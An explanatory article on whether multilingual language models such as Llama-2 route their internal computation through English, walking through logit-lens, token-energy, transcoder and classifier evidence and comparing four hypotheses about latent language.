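# Language-independent concept features and whether language models think in English

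## What would it mean for a language model to think in English?

A multilingual language model is a computer program that continues text in multiple languages, often several dozen. It learns from a very large body of writing, usually mostly in English. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky et al., 2024) reports that English makes up 89.7% of the training text for Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, while German makes up 0.17% and Chinese 0.13%. Yet Llama-2 can write in German or Chinese when prompted to. It might do this by translating everything into English, working there and translating the result back. It might instead have learned meanings that belong to no particular language, or keep a separate process for each language. Which of these it does matters in practice, because a model that passes everything through English might carry English grammar, metaphors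 and assumptions into what it writes in Estonian.

### From "petit" to "grand"

A competent language model completes the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "* (the opposite of "small" is) with "grand". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses this example and traces the same question in English, French and Chinese through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model made by Anthropic.

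The model first splits the text into tokens, which are units of text, often words or parts of words. Llama-2 has a fixed vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and Claude 3.5 Haiku splits "contraire" into more than one. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers that it learned in training. This list has 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 model and 8,192 in the largest. The model then works only with vectors until it produces an answer.

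The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest Llama-2 and 80 in the largest. Both models are transformers, a design in which each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, so that the final quotation mark can pick up that the sentence concerns an opposite and that the word in question is "petit". The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position by itself. Whatever a layer computes, it adds to the vector already in place. For a single token position, in a shortened form of the notation that Wendler and colleagues use,

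$$h^{(j)} = h^{(j-1)} + \Delta^{(j)}$$

where $h^{(j)}$ is the hidden state, the vector that the model holds for that position after layer $j$, and $\Delta^{(j)}$ is what layer $j$ adds. The layer works out this addition from the vectors at the same position and at earlier ones, never from later ones.

The last layer $m$ is followed by the unembedding, a matrix $U$ with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the hidden state at the final position gives each token a score, $z = Uh^{(m)}$, and the model turns the scores into probabilities proportional to $e^{z}$. If the model gets the answer right, "grand" has the highest score. The model adds that token to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

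When a language model answers a French prompt in French, it computes dozens of layers of vectors between the input and the output, and none of them is labeled with a language. The claim that the model thinks in English is about what those vectors resemble or what they do.

"Think" also has a narrow meaning here. It refers to the computation inside the model's layers, not the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. Anyone can identify the language of written reasoning, and users can change it. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), a translated opening phrase is enough to change the language. The written account may also differ from the computation. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school, carrying the one, but their tracing showed one pathway estimating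 the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. In the tests of *HealMed* (2026), the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-72B wrote its reasoning in English for Thai questions and in Japanese for Japanese ones, but this does not show which language, if any, its hidden states resemble.

### Reading hidden states and changing them

The simplest way to look inside a language model is the logit lens. Hidden states have the same length in every layer, so a researcher can take one from layer 40 of 80, apply the unembedding as though layer 40 were the last, and see which tokens it makes most likely. When Llama-2 translates the French "fleur" into Chinese, the lens shows the English "flower" in middle layers before the Chinese word appears. Much of the present debate stems from this observation. The lens shows only what affects the next token, so it misses information that a layer stores for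 later layers, or shows it as noise.

A tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer, trained to match the model's final output. This helps when a middle layer's vectors do not line up with the unembedding. Wendler and colleagues avoided it because a correction trained to predict the final Chinese word would tend to hide an intermediate English stage, which they wanted to detect.

Researchers use the term "latent language" for the language that a method attributes to a middle-layer hidden state. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, treat it as an estimate rather than an observed fact about the model. Their finding that different methods assign different languages to the same hidden states supports this.

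Another approach breaks the model's activations (its internal numbers) down into features. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to one identifiable property of the input or the planned output, such as smallness or the text's being in French. Single neurons rarely work as features because most respond to several unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. A language-independent feature responds to the same meaning in several languages. For example, "small", "petit" and "小" would all activate a language-independent feature for smallness. Some researchers call these features "language-agnostic" or "multilingual". A language-specific feature responds to text in one language or a few, or makes the model more likely to produce such text.

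To find features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary and then rebuilds the activations from those few. During training, a penalty on activity keeps the number of active features low. People then name each feature by looking at the passages that activate it, which requires some judgement.

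A cross-layer transcoder is a feature dictionary that reproduces what the layers compute, so that links between features can be traced. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who developed the approach in *Circuit Tracing*, rebuild the MLP output of layer $\ell$ as

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ lists how active each feature of layer $\ell'$ is, and the matrix $W_{dec}$ fixes how much each of them contributes to layer $\ell$. A feature thus reads from one layer and can write to that layer and every later one. The dictionary that Lindsey and colleagues used for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

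The copy is imperfect. On an 18-layer test model, the best copy that Ameisen and colleagues built produced the same next token as the original for half of their test prompts. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given and does not explain them. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat a traced circuit as a hypothesis about the real model, and test it by interfering with the real model and checking its output.

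Activation patching is one way to interfere. A researcher runs the model on the "petit" prompt, runs it again with "chaud" (hot) in place of "petit", and copies a hidden state from the second run into the first. If the answer changes from "grand" to "froid" (cold), that hidden state carried the word whose opposite the model gives. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) uses a related method, causal tracing, which finds the layers that hold a fact by comparing clean hidden states with ones that have lost the relevant information.

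Researchers add a steering vector $v_l$ to a model's hidden states to push its output toward a topic or a language. The update is $h_l \leftarrow h_l + \gamma v_l$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength. In an example from Schut and colleagues, subtracting the hidden state for "hate" from the one for "love" gives a $v_l$ that makes the text more loving. The same method can produce a vector that pushes the output toward German.

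### The interlingua before language models

The idea that translation might go through a common intermediate form is much older than these tools. Leibniz planned a universal code of concepts, and John Wilkins published a similar scheme in 1668. The American mathematician Warren Weaver gave that role to English when he wrote to Norbert Wiener about machine translation in 1947. In the letter, which History of Information reproduces in *Warren Weaver Suggests Applying Cryptanalysis Techniques to Translation*, he imagines looking at a Russian article, telling himself, "This is really written in English," and treating the Russian as a code to break. Wiener was not optimistic about the idea.

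Within a decade, researchers in Cambridge were working on the other idea. The Cambridge Language Research Unit's *Report on Research* (1956) includes a piece on mechanical translation through an interlingua, a representation of meaning that all languages share and that is identical to none of them. Richens (1958) described a program for translating any language into any other with two dictionaries, one into the interlingua and one out of it. One advantage is that an interlingua requires fewer components. Translating directly among a hundred languages takes 9,900 translators, one for each ordered pair, whereas an interlingua takes 200 components, one in and one out for each language. But defining an interlingua proved very hard outside narrow subjects. Most practical systems translated directly between pairs of languages or used a pivot language, which is an actual language, usually English,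 that the input is translated into before being translated into the output language.

Neural networks brought back the interlingua in a form that nobody had to write by hand. In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016) trained a single network on several language pairs at once, with a marker at the start of each sentence to indicate the target language. A network trained only on Portuguese–English and English–Spanish examples could translate Portuguese directly into Spanish. It scored 21.6 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. A network trained on both pairs in both directions scored 24.8. Translating through English in two explicit steps still scored higher, at 30.9, and for Spanish into Japanese it scored about twice as high as direct translation.

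Johnson and colleagues then had a network translate 74 sentences between English, Japanese and Korean in all six directions, and plotted nearly 10,000 of its internal vectors. Vectors for sentences with the same meaning clustered together, whatever the language, and they took this as early evidence of an interlingua. In the Portuguese–Spanish network, however, many translations between the pair it had not been trained on formed a separate region, and translation quality tended to fall as the distance from the trained pairs grew (a correlation of −0.42).

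This result is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence for a language-neutral code than the word "interlingua" implies. The Japanese and Korean training examples were all paired with English, so the clustering by meaning is as consistent with a shared code biased toward English as with a neutral one. The result also may not carry over to language models. Google's network learned from matched translations, which directly encourage similar treatment of equivalent sentences, while a language model learns mainly by predicting the next token of text. *A neural interlingua for multilingual machine translation* (2018) deliberately builds a shared representation into the network, whereas any such representation in a language model arose without being designed.

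### Four hypotheses

"The model thinks in English" runs together at least two claims, and there are two ways of denying it.

Under hypothesis A, the English pivot, the model converts content into English words, works on those and converts the result back. This is the popular version of the idea. Wendler and colleagues quote a news report in which the machine "thinks in English" and translates into Estonian at the last moment. Under hypothesis B, the middle layers form a concept space, where hidden states represent meaning rather than the words of a language, and no language is favoured. This would be an interlingua in the old sense. Under hypothesis C, languages also share a concept space, but it lies closer to English than to other languages, so the concept of smallness is nearer to "small" than to "petit". Under hypothesis D, languages share no concept space. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts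 of a large language model* (2025) illustrates this possibility with a "French Claude" and a "Chinese Claude" that run in parallel.

All four accounts concern the model's middle layers. Under any of them, the first layers have to process French input and the last layers have to produce French output, so language-specific features at either end are not evidence for D. Under A, B and C, the model also needs a separate record of which language to answer in. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* describes such a division, in which one process maintains the target language and another represents the meaning.

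The table lists the results to expect under each hypothesis. The swap in the third column replaces "small" with "hot" inside the French prompt, using middle-layer features or hidden states from an English run.

| Hypothesis | Decoding the middle layers of a French prompt | Swapping in a concept from an English run | A model trained without English |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. English pivot | English words, including grammatical ones | Works: the model answers "froid" | No English pivot can form; another dominant language may take its place |
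| B. Neutral concept space | Words for the concept in several languages with no regular favourite, or nothing readable | Works, and equally well between any two languages | The shared space forms as before |
| C. Concept space closer to English | English words for the concept ahead of their equivalents in other languages | Works, perhaps best with material from English | The shared space forms, and leans toward whichever language dominates |
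| D. Separate processing | French words as soon as anything is readable | Fails, or disrupts the answer | French works as before |

The last column is the most expensive to check because it requires training models. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports an experiment of this type, which retrained models on different ratios of English to other languages.

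Published labels do not always match these four. Schut and colleagues distinguish three hypotheses (English-centric, language-agnostic and language-specific), and the first covers both A and C. They also count Wendler and colleagues' findings as evidence for a language-agnostic space, although Wendler and colleagues place their concept space closer to English. So two groups can disagree about whether a model "thinks in English" while holding fairly similar views of what happens inside it.

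A and C are the hardest pair to tell apart, because under both of them the logit lens should show English words for the main concepts. They differ in what else the hidden state contains. For example, the English word "light" covers both the French "léger" (not heavy) and "clair" (not dark), and German also has separate words for these two meanings. A model that passed on only the English word should sometimes confuse them when it translates from French into German. If the middle layers instead hold a concept that lies near the word "light", the distinction can survive, but the lens would print the same English word in either case.

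## Why do the middle layers of Llama-2 decode to English words?

Wendler and colleagues believed that nobody had yet tested the English-pivot idea empirically. Using the logit lens, they found English words in the middle layers of every Llama-2 model, on nearly every task they tried. For example, the English "flower" appeared between "fleur" and its Chinese translation. They still did not conclude that the model translates into English, because most of a middle-layer hidden state has almost no effect on the tokens that the lens displays.

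### The training text

Llama-2 suits this question because Meta published both the model's weights and the mix of languages in its training data. Few developers publish that mix, so *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimated it for other widely used open-weight models by having each one generate 100,000 pieces of text and counting the languages. By that estimate, they all lean strongly toward English.

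Meta's technical report, *Llama 2* (2023), lists 89.70% of the model's training text as English and 8.38% as "unknown", which is partly programming code. No other language reaches 0.2%, and there are about 690 English documents for every Chinese one. The report warns that the model may not be suitable for use in other languages. But the corpus contains two trillion tokens, so even a tiny share is a lot of text to learn from. Wendler and colleagues estimate that it includes 3.4 billion German tokens and 2.6 billion Chinese tokens, though the conversion is rough because Meta's shares appear to count documents.

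They tested all three sizes of the model, 7B (7 billion parameters), 13B and 70B.

### Prompts with one right answer

The logit lens gives probabilities for tokens, not languages, and many tokens belong to more than one language. The token "an", for example, is a word in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues therefore built three kinds of prompts whose next token was obvious and could belong to only one language.

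The translation prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth word without one. Its last two lines are:

```
Français: "montagne" - 中文: "山"
Français: "fleur" - 中文: "
```

The label 中文 means "Chinese", and the correct continuation is "花" ("flower"). The prompt contains no instruction to translate and no English. The repetition prompt has the same layout with Chinese on both sides, so the model only has to copy the last word. In the cloze prompt, the model has to fill in a missing word after two solved examples. For "flower", the sentence describes something that people often give as a gift and that grows in gardens. GPT-4 wrote these sentences in English, and the researchers translated them into the other languages with DeepL, a machine translation service.

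The lens shows only the next token, so a word split into several tokens never appears whole. Wendler and colleagues therefore searched Llama-2's vocabulary for single-token Chinese words whose English translations are also single tokens. They found 139, mostly nouns. The lens gives a probability for both words in each pair, such as "花" and "flower", so the two can be compared directly.

They then translated the list into German, French and Russian and dropped every word that begins with the same token as its English equivalent. The French "photographier" went because it starts with the same "photo" token as "photograph". This left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words, but most of those are not single tokens. Only 45 of the German words are, with 31 of the French and 15 of the Russian. For the rest, the researchers added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the word:

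$$P(\text{lang} = \ell) = \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{Start}(w)} P(t)$$

Here $w$ is the correct word in language $\ell$, and $\text{Start}(w)$ is the set of tokens it could start with. For "flower", the set includes fragments such as "fl" and "flow". The measure slightly overestimates the probability of $w$, since some of the probability on "fl" belongs to other words, but fragments are counted on both sides of the comparison.

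### From "fleur" to "花" by way of "flower"

Wendler and colleagues applied the lens after every layer at the last position of the prompt, the quotation mark that opens the missing word. For "fleur", the lens gives nothing sensible in the early layers, then "flower", and then "花".

The averages over 353 translation prompts (120 from German, 118 from French and 115 from Russian, all into Chinese) follow the same pattern. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese nor the English word has any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rises steeply and then declines. The probability of the Chinese word rises slowly, passes that of the English word, and increases sharply in the last five layers. This happens in all three model sizes, on both cloze and translation prompts. Robert West, who heads the laboratory, said in the ETH Board's *Does Artificial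 Intelligence work in English?* that the model mostly predicted the English word "although English doesn't pop up anywhere in this task".

The French word is missing from this sequence. In translation between two other languages, the word in the input language had a probability of zero at every layer, so the lens output went from noise straight to English. The cloze results are stronger evidence against hypothesis D, that the model processes each language separately. A German cloze prompt contains only German and calls for a German answer, so under this hypothesis the first word the lens decodes should be German, but the English equivalent comes first.

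For the 70B model, Wendler and colleagues divided the 80 layers into three phases, using prompts that ask for a Chinese translation:

| Phase | Layers | Entropy of the lens's prediction | Token energy | More probable word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither |
| 2 | 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 3 | 71–80 | low | rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

Entropy, $H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$, measures how widely the probabilities $p_t$ are spread over the vocabulary. If all 32,000 tokens were equally likely, it would be about 15 bits, so 14 bits is close to random guessing. In the second phase, entropy is only one or two bits, equivalent to a choice among two to four equally likely tokens. The lens therefore strongly favours English in this phase and puts most of the probability on very few tokens. Token energy measures how much of the hidden state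 relates to the next token, and the argument against an English pivot depends on this measure.

The researchers also drew a two-dimensional map of the 70B model translating from German into Chinese. They defined the distance between a hidden state $h$ and a token $t$ as $-\log P(t \mid h)$, so a token lies near the hidden states that make it likely. The English tokens form one cluster and the Chinese tokens another, and the path from layer 1 to layer 80 passes through the English cluster before reaching the Chinese one. The clusters suggest that a hidden state that favours "flower" also raises the probability of other English words, as it would if one component of the vector represented the language. The map is not independent evidence for the detour through English, because its distances come from the same lens.

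### A concept vector that leans toward English

A toy example with three numbers per vector shows how the lens can print a confident English word when the vector is not mainly English. Let the first number stand for the concept of a flower, the second for language (positive for English, negative for Chinese) and the third for everything else the model needs to keep, such as the context. The rows of the unembedding for the two words are

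$$u_{\text{flower}} = (1,\ 1,\ 0), \qquad u_{\text{花}} = (1,\ -1,\ 0)$$

and the middle-layer hidden state is $h = (2,\ 0.3,\ 5)$. Each word's score is its row multiplied by $h$, number by number, and summed:

$$z_{\text{flower}} = 2 + 0.3 + 0 = 2.3, \qquad z_{\text{花}} = 2 - 0.3 + 0 = 1.7$$

Between these two words, the English one gets

$$\frac{e^{2.3}}{e^{2.3} + e^{1.7}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.6}} \approx 65\%$$

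of the probability. The concept component adds 2 to both scores and cancels out. Only the language component separates them, and the gap between the scores is twice its size. With a language component of 1.0 instead of 0.3, the scores become 3 and 1, and English gets about 88%. The concept component is still twice as large as the language component, and the largest number in the vector, the 5, has no effect on either score. Someone looking only at the lens would see "flower" at 88% and have no sign of it.

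In the real model, an even smaller tilt toward English is enough. Llama-2 rescales its hidden states to a fixed length, which is about 90 in the 70B model, while the rows of its unembedding have an average length of about 1.5. For the lens to make "flower" 99 times as probable as "花", their scores must differ by $\ln 99$, or about 4.6. If the two rows are at right angles, the difference between them has a length of about 2.1. A hidden state then produces the required gap when it tilts about 1.4 degrees toward "flower" from a direction where both words score the same. The right-angle assumption is crude, but the calculation shows that a nearly certain English reading is compatible with a slight English bias.

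The bias toward English could also come from the word vectors. Wendler and colleagues give a three-dimensional sketch in which the concept is sweetness and every vector lies on a sphere. The hidden state starts at the north pole, far from all words, and turns toward the concept in the second phase. English words are then more probable because their vectors have a stronger concept component, even though the hidden state has not turned toward English. The toy numbers can reproduce this with a hidden state that has no language component, $(2,\ 0,\ 5)$, and a vector of $(1.3,\ 1,\ 0)$ for "flower". The scores are 2.6 and 2.0, and English again gets 65%.

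So the logit lens result fits two explanations. The middle layers may lean toward English, or they may be neutral and only look English because the lens reads them through a vocabulary that leans toward English. The second explanation would be closer to hypothesis B than to C. Later tests of the logit lens address how much of the English reading comes from the method itself.

### Measuring what the lens leaves out

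In the toy example, the third number has no effect on the next token. No direction is completely irrelevant in the real unembedding, because the token vectors span all 8,192 dimensions, but they vary more in some directions than in others. The quarter of the directions in which they vary most accounts for half of their total variance, and 54% of the directions account for 80%. A hidden state can therefore lie mostly in directions where the token vectors have little extent. Information stored there barely changes the token scores, but later layers can still use it.

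Token energy puts a number on this. Wendler and colleagues define its square as

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\,\lVert \hat{U}h \rVert_2^2 \,/\, \lVert h \rVert_2^2}{\frac{1}{v^2}\,\lVert \hat{U}\hat{U}^{\top} \rVert_F^2} = \frac{v}{d}\,\frac{\lVert \hat{U}h \rVert_2^2}{\lVert \hat{U}\hat{U}^{\top} \rVert_F^2}$$

where $v$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, $d$ is the length of the list of numbers in each vector, and $\hat{U}$ is the unembedding with every row rescaled to length 1.

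In the top of the first fraction, multiplying the hidden state $h$ by $\hat{U}$ gives one number per token, equal to the length of $h$ times the cosine of the angle between $h$ and that token's vector. Squaring these numbers, averaging them over the $v$ tokens and dividing by the squared length of $h$ gives the mean squared cosine. It is high when $h$ points along directions common among the token vectors, and low when $h$ is nearly at right angles to most of them.

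The denominator is the mean squared cosine between pairs of tokens. The matrix $\hat{U}\hat{U}^{\top}$ holds the cosine between every pair, $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ adds up the squares of its entries, and dividing by $v^2$ gives the mean. An energy of 100% therefore means that the hidden state lies as close to the tokens as a typical token does. The shorter form on the right follows because the squared length of a rescaled hidden state is exactly $d$.

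In the first version of the toy example, $h = (2,\ 0.3,\ 5)$ has cosines of 0.30 with "flower" and 0.22 with "花", so the mean squared cosine is 0.07. Because the two tokens are at right angles, the same average over all four pairings (each token with itself and with the other) is 0.5. The squared energy is 0.07 / 0.5 = 0.14, so the energy is about 37%. Setting the third component of $h$ to zero raises the energy to 100%, but the lens still gives 65% to "flower" and 35% to "花".

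In the 70B model, the energy stays near 20% through layer 70, then rises to 30% as the Chinese word takes over. The formula averages squared cosines, and their mean rises from 4% to 9% of the level for a typical token.

### Concepts or English words

Explicitly translating prompts into English often improves a model's answers in other languages, so a model trained mostly on English might plausibly learn to translate into English internally. Wendler and colleagues reject this explanation because of the second phase, layers 41 to 70. In these layers the lens gives an English word almost all the probability, but the token energy is no higher than in the earlier layers, where the lens output was noise. If the hidden state represented the word "flower", it should resemble the states of the last ten layers, which are ready to produce a token. Instead, most of it points in directions that hardly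 affect the next token.

They propose that these directions hold a richer representation of the concept, along with the context and the language the answer should be in. On this account, the first phase joins word fragments into words and words into larger units. The second represents the concept that comes next. The third turns that concept into a word in the target language and discards whatever isn't needed for the next token, which is why the energy rises. They write that English could still count as a pivot, but in a semantic sense rather than a purely lexical one, which is hypothesis C.

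The energy measurements fit hypothesis C, but they do not rule out A. A model that did convert "fleur" into the English word would still have to store the context and the target language, which would also lower its token energy. Low energy therefore shows that the hidden state contains more than an English word, but not that the extra content belongs to the concept of a flower. The contrast with the third phase is also modest, since the energy reaches only 30% even just before the model outputs "花". Separating A from C requires a more direct test, such as checking whether the middle layers distinguish the two meanings of "light". *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?* uses a different method, activation patching, to look for the proposed concept space.

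The difference matters in practice. In the ETH Board article, West warns that feeding a model English content and translating the result back loses any nuance that English cannot express. An internal English pivot would cause the same loss on every prompt, whereas a concept space near English might avoid it, though it could still influence the model's choices in subtler ways. Wendler and colleagues did not test for such effects, but they suggest using experiments from psycholinguistics on concepts whose emotional values differ between languages.

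### Words that the vocabulary splits

Chinese repetition prompts were the only exception to the English-first pattern. When the model only had to copy a Chinese word, that word's probability rose along with the English word's, or faster. For German, French and Russian, English still came first, though the output language rose earlier than on the other tasks. Passing through English seems odd for a copying task. The researchers suggest that the model must first identify the task as copying, and that it does this in the concept space.

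Tokenization may explain the exception. All the Chinese words are single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. If "花" has its own row in the unembedding, a hidden state that represents a flower can score highly on that row in the middle layers. If the vocabulary splits the German "Blume" into, say, "Bl" and "ume", no row represents the whole word, and "Bl" has little to do with flowers. The English word "flower" does have its own row, so the lens would show English during the extra layers the model would need to get from the concept to the first German fragment.

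According to *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), a study that infers training data from tokenizers, Llama-2 reused the tokenizer of the first Llama. That model's training data was mainly English, and its Wikipedia portion covered only 20 languages, all in Latin or Cyrillic script. English words are therefore likely to have their own tokens, while words in other languages are often split into pieces.

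The evidence for the tokenization explanation is thin, and Wendler and colleagues became more cautious in how they worded it. Their February 2024 draft stated that languages with more single-token words stray further from the English-first pattern. The version published that August drops this sentence and says only that the detour through English "seems" less pronounced where a language has its own tokens. Prompted by reviewers, they also tested the 7B model on Estonian, a language too rare in the training text to appear in Meta's table. Only one of their 99 Estonian words is a single token, so the tokenization explanation predicts an especially long English phase. English did come first on the translation prompts, but on the copying prompts Estonian behaved most like Chinese, with the Estonian word already more probable than the English one in the middle layers.

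Perhaps the model copies the first fragment of an Estonian word without recognizing the word, in which case the lens would have little of a concept to display. The study did not check this. Chinese also differs from German, French and Russian in its script and its lack of spaces between words, as well as in its tokens, so comparing these languages cannot isolate the effect of tokenization. A cleaner test would change only the tokenizer. Wendler and colleagues recommend trying less English-centred tokenizers, and Meta has since moved in that direction. *Data Mixture Inference* estimates that 48.5% of the text used to create the new entries in Llama 3's vocabulary was not English.

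### One model family and single words

The main results come from one family of models, Llama-2. An appendix reports matching results on the Chinese prompts for Mistral-7B, which is from a different developer. The method requires access to a model's weights, so it doesn't work on the closed models that most people use. The tested models were also all trained mostly on English, or probably were. Later studies of models with other training mixes examine whether another dominant language would take the place of English.

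Wendler and colleagues call their tasks toy-like and say they understand little about the structure of the full, high-dimensional concept space. They know it has room for more than the next word, but not how concepts are arranged in it.

Using single words also limits how well the experiments can test hypothesis A, which predicts English grammatical words in the middle layers, not just English names for things. The word lists consist mostly of nouns with one clear translation, and the researchers gave DeepL the cloze sentences as context so that ambiguous words would be translated in the intended sense. This makes the measurements easier to interpret, but it excludes cases where an English word and a concept would differ. Schut and colleagues later studied open-ended text, where grammatical words and content words can be compared.

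## How much of the English reading comes from the measuring method?

The logit lens turns any hidden state into token probabilities that add up to 100%. Even a state that belonged to no language would make some word more likely than the rest, and that word would usually belong to a language. So when the middle layers of Llama-2 decode to "flower", some of the English may come from the lens.

Bayazit and colleagues looked for this effect by applying three methods to the same hidden states, in up to 12 models and 27 languages. The results differed systematically by method. The logit lens detected the most English, and a method that ignores the vocabulary detected less. This doesn't show that the second method is right, because it has biases too and there is no independent record of a model's true latent language to check either method against.

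### Three ways to assign a language to a hidden state

The logit lens relies on the unembedding, which training fits to the last layer only, so the lens can misread a middle layer that stores information in another format. *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Shani and Basirat, 2025) cites tests in which the lens failed on modern models, including the multilingual model BLOOM. The lens's top prediction was often just the token the model had read.

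The tuned lens corrects this mismatch, but Wendler and colleagues objected that its training would "optimize away" any English stage. Finding no English with a tuned lens is therefore weak evidence that there is none, though any English it did find would be much harder to dismiss. Bayazit and colleagues trained their tuned lenses on separate web text, balanced across 27 languages. This keeps the test prompts out of the training but doesn't answer the objection, because the lenses are still trained to match the model's own last layer.

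A geometric classifier does without the vocabulary. Shani and Basirat proposed the version that Bayazit and colleagues adopted, a Gaussian mixture with one component per language. The researcher runs sample sentences in each language through the model, collects the hidden states at one layer, compresses them to fewer dimensions, and records the mean $\mu_\ell$ and covariance $\Sigma_\ell$ (the spread) for each language $\ell$. Each language then becomes a bell-shaped cloud of points. For a new compressed hidden state $h$, the probability of language $\ell$ is

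$$q(\ell) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(h;\ \mu_\ell, \Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_{\ell'} \mathcal{N}(h;\ \mu_{\ell'}, \Sigma_{\ell'})}$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the density of a language's cloud at $h$.

These probabilities also add up to 1, so the classifier still assigns a language to a hidden state that belongs to none. Suppose hidden states consist of a single number, with French centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and Hindi centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 2. A hidden state at −4 is closer to the French centre (3 away) than to the Hindi centre (5 away). But it is 3 standard deviations from French and only 2.5 from Hindi, so the classifier gives Hindi a probability of about 66%. The classifier tends to assign hidden states far from every language to the language whose hidden states are most spread out.

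| Method | What it compares the hidden state with | What researchers fit it to | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The model's token vectors | Nothing | Toward languages with many whole-word tokens, and noise in early layers |
| Tuned lens | The same token vectors, after an adjustment | The model's final layer | Toward the output language |
| Gaussian mixture | Clouds of hidden states from each language | Sample text with a known language | Toward the input language, and perhaps its script |

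The methods also measure different things. A hidden state could hold the English word "flower" together with a record that the surrounding text is French. The lens might then give English and the classifier French, and both would be correct. A classifier that detects French in the middle layers therefore does not refute hypothesis A, because under that hypothesis the model also keeps a record of the output language.

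### Known answers and open text

The 12 models range from GPT-2, an English model from 2019, to Apertus-8B, a multilingual model developed in Switzerland. Bayazit and colleagues ordered them by accuracy on INCLUDE, a set of questions that test regional knowledge in many languages. Llama-2-7B scores 27.7%, Cohere's Aya-23-8B 40.1% and Apertus-8B 53.1%. Apertus is also the best of the three at predicting text across the 27 languages, but Llama-2 is slightly better than Aya-23 at this task (1.22 bits per byte against 1.26, where lower is better), so whether Aya-23 counts as more multilingual than Llama-2 depends on the measure used.

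The controlled tasks follow the earlier Llama-2 study. The model copies a word, fills a gap in a sentence, or translates, with 16,146 translation prompts across nine languages. Bayazit and colleagues also used the same scoring, except that they kept words that start with the same token as their English equivalents. Some probability therefore counts for both languages, which could make English look stronger than it is.

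The open-ended tasks have no list of right answers. They use news and Wikipedia sentences in up to 27 languages, and 882 INCLUDE questions in ten languages. For the two lenses, the researchers decoded a short continuation from a middle layer and passed it to GlotLID, a program that identifies the language of a text. They then converted its scores into probabilities over the candidate languages, so even a garbled continuation gets assigned a language. The classifier read hidden states from the same window of five positions, which starts at the middle of the prompt.

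Each method gives a probability $q(\ell)$ for every candidate language, and four measures summarize the results:

- Entropy, now computed over languages instead of tokens, is high when many languages share the probability.
- Dominance, $D = \max_\ell q(\ell)$, is the probability of the top language.
- Pivot rate is the share of prompts whose top language is not the language of the task.
- Agreement is the share of prompts for which two methods have the same top language.

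Suppose the logit lens gives English 0.5, French 0.3 and Turkish 0.2 for a French prompt. The entropy is 1.49 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three languages. Dominance is 0.5, and the prompt counts as a pivot to English. If the classifier gives French 0.6, the two methods disagree.

"Pivot" overstates this result. The term means only that another language ranked highest, and a language can rank highest among 21 candidates with a probability of just 6%. A top ranking does not show that any content passed through that language.

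### More English through the lens than in the geometry

In the controlled tasks, the logit lens gave similar results to those of the earlier study. The language signal is weak in early layers and becomes clear later. Copying gives the sharpest signal, probably because the answer is already in the prompt, while gap-filling spreads the probability over more languages. The differences between models are larger:

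| Model | Logit lens, translation without English as source or target | Gaussian mixture, open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | English often keeps a fairly high probability across layers | Dominance drops near the start, then recovers; pivots go to English and to other languages |
| Aya-23-8B | Weaker English | The same drop and recovery, with a marked but temporary rise in pivots to English |
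| Apertus-8B | Weaker still; the target language rises earlier | Dominance stays low until the late layers; pivots go almost entirely to languages other than English |

On the open-ended questions, the logit lens gave English substantially more probability than in the controlled tasks. The classifier gave less to English and more to the language of the prompt, particularly between 50% and 75% of the way through the layers. The gap was widest for models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1-8B, where the lens still showed a lot of English in layers that the classifier already assigned to the prompt's language.

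The tuned lens also favoured the prompt's language. It agreed with the classifier against the third method because training pulls the tuned lens toward the output language, while the classifier learns to recognize the input language, and with an open-ended French prompt both languages are French. A translation prompt would separate them, but the comparison of all three methods used only open-ended questions.

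The classifier and the logit lens point to different conclusions about OLMo-2-7B, a model trained mostly on English. Its dominance under the classifier is high in nearly every layer, so its hidden states stay clearly separated by language. On its own, this would support hypothesis D, that the model processes each language separately. But the logit lens finds a moderate rate of pivots in the same model, which Bayazit and colleagues attribute to an English bias in the path to the output. Both results could hold if the model shares concepts across languages and also strongly encodes the input language.

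The disagreement does not come from the test material. When the researchers changed the subject of the questions or the set of candidate languages, the curves kept much the same shape, though going from 9 candidate languages to 21 lowered dominance and raised the pivot rate, as expected. The researchers also found little sign that instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, shifts hidden states toward English. They had suspected it would because its data is often less multilingual.

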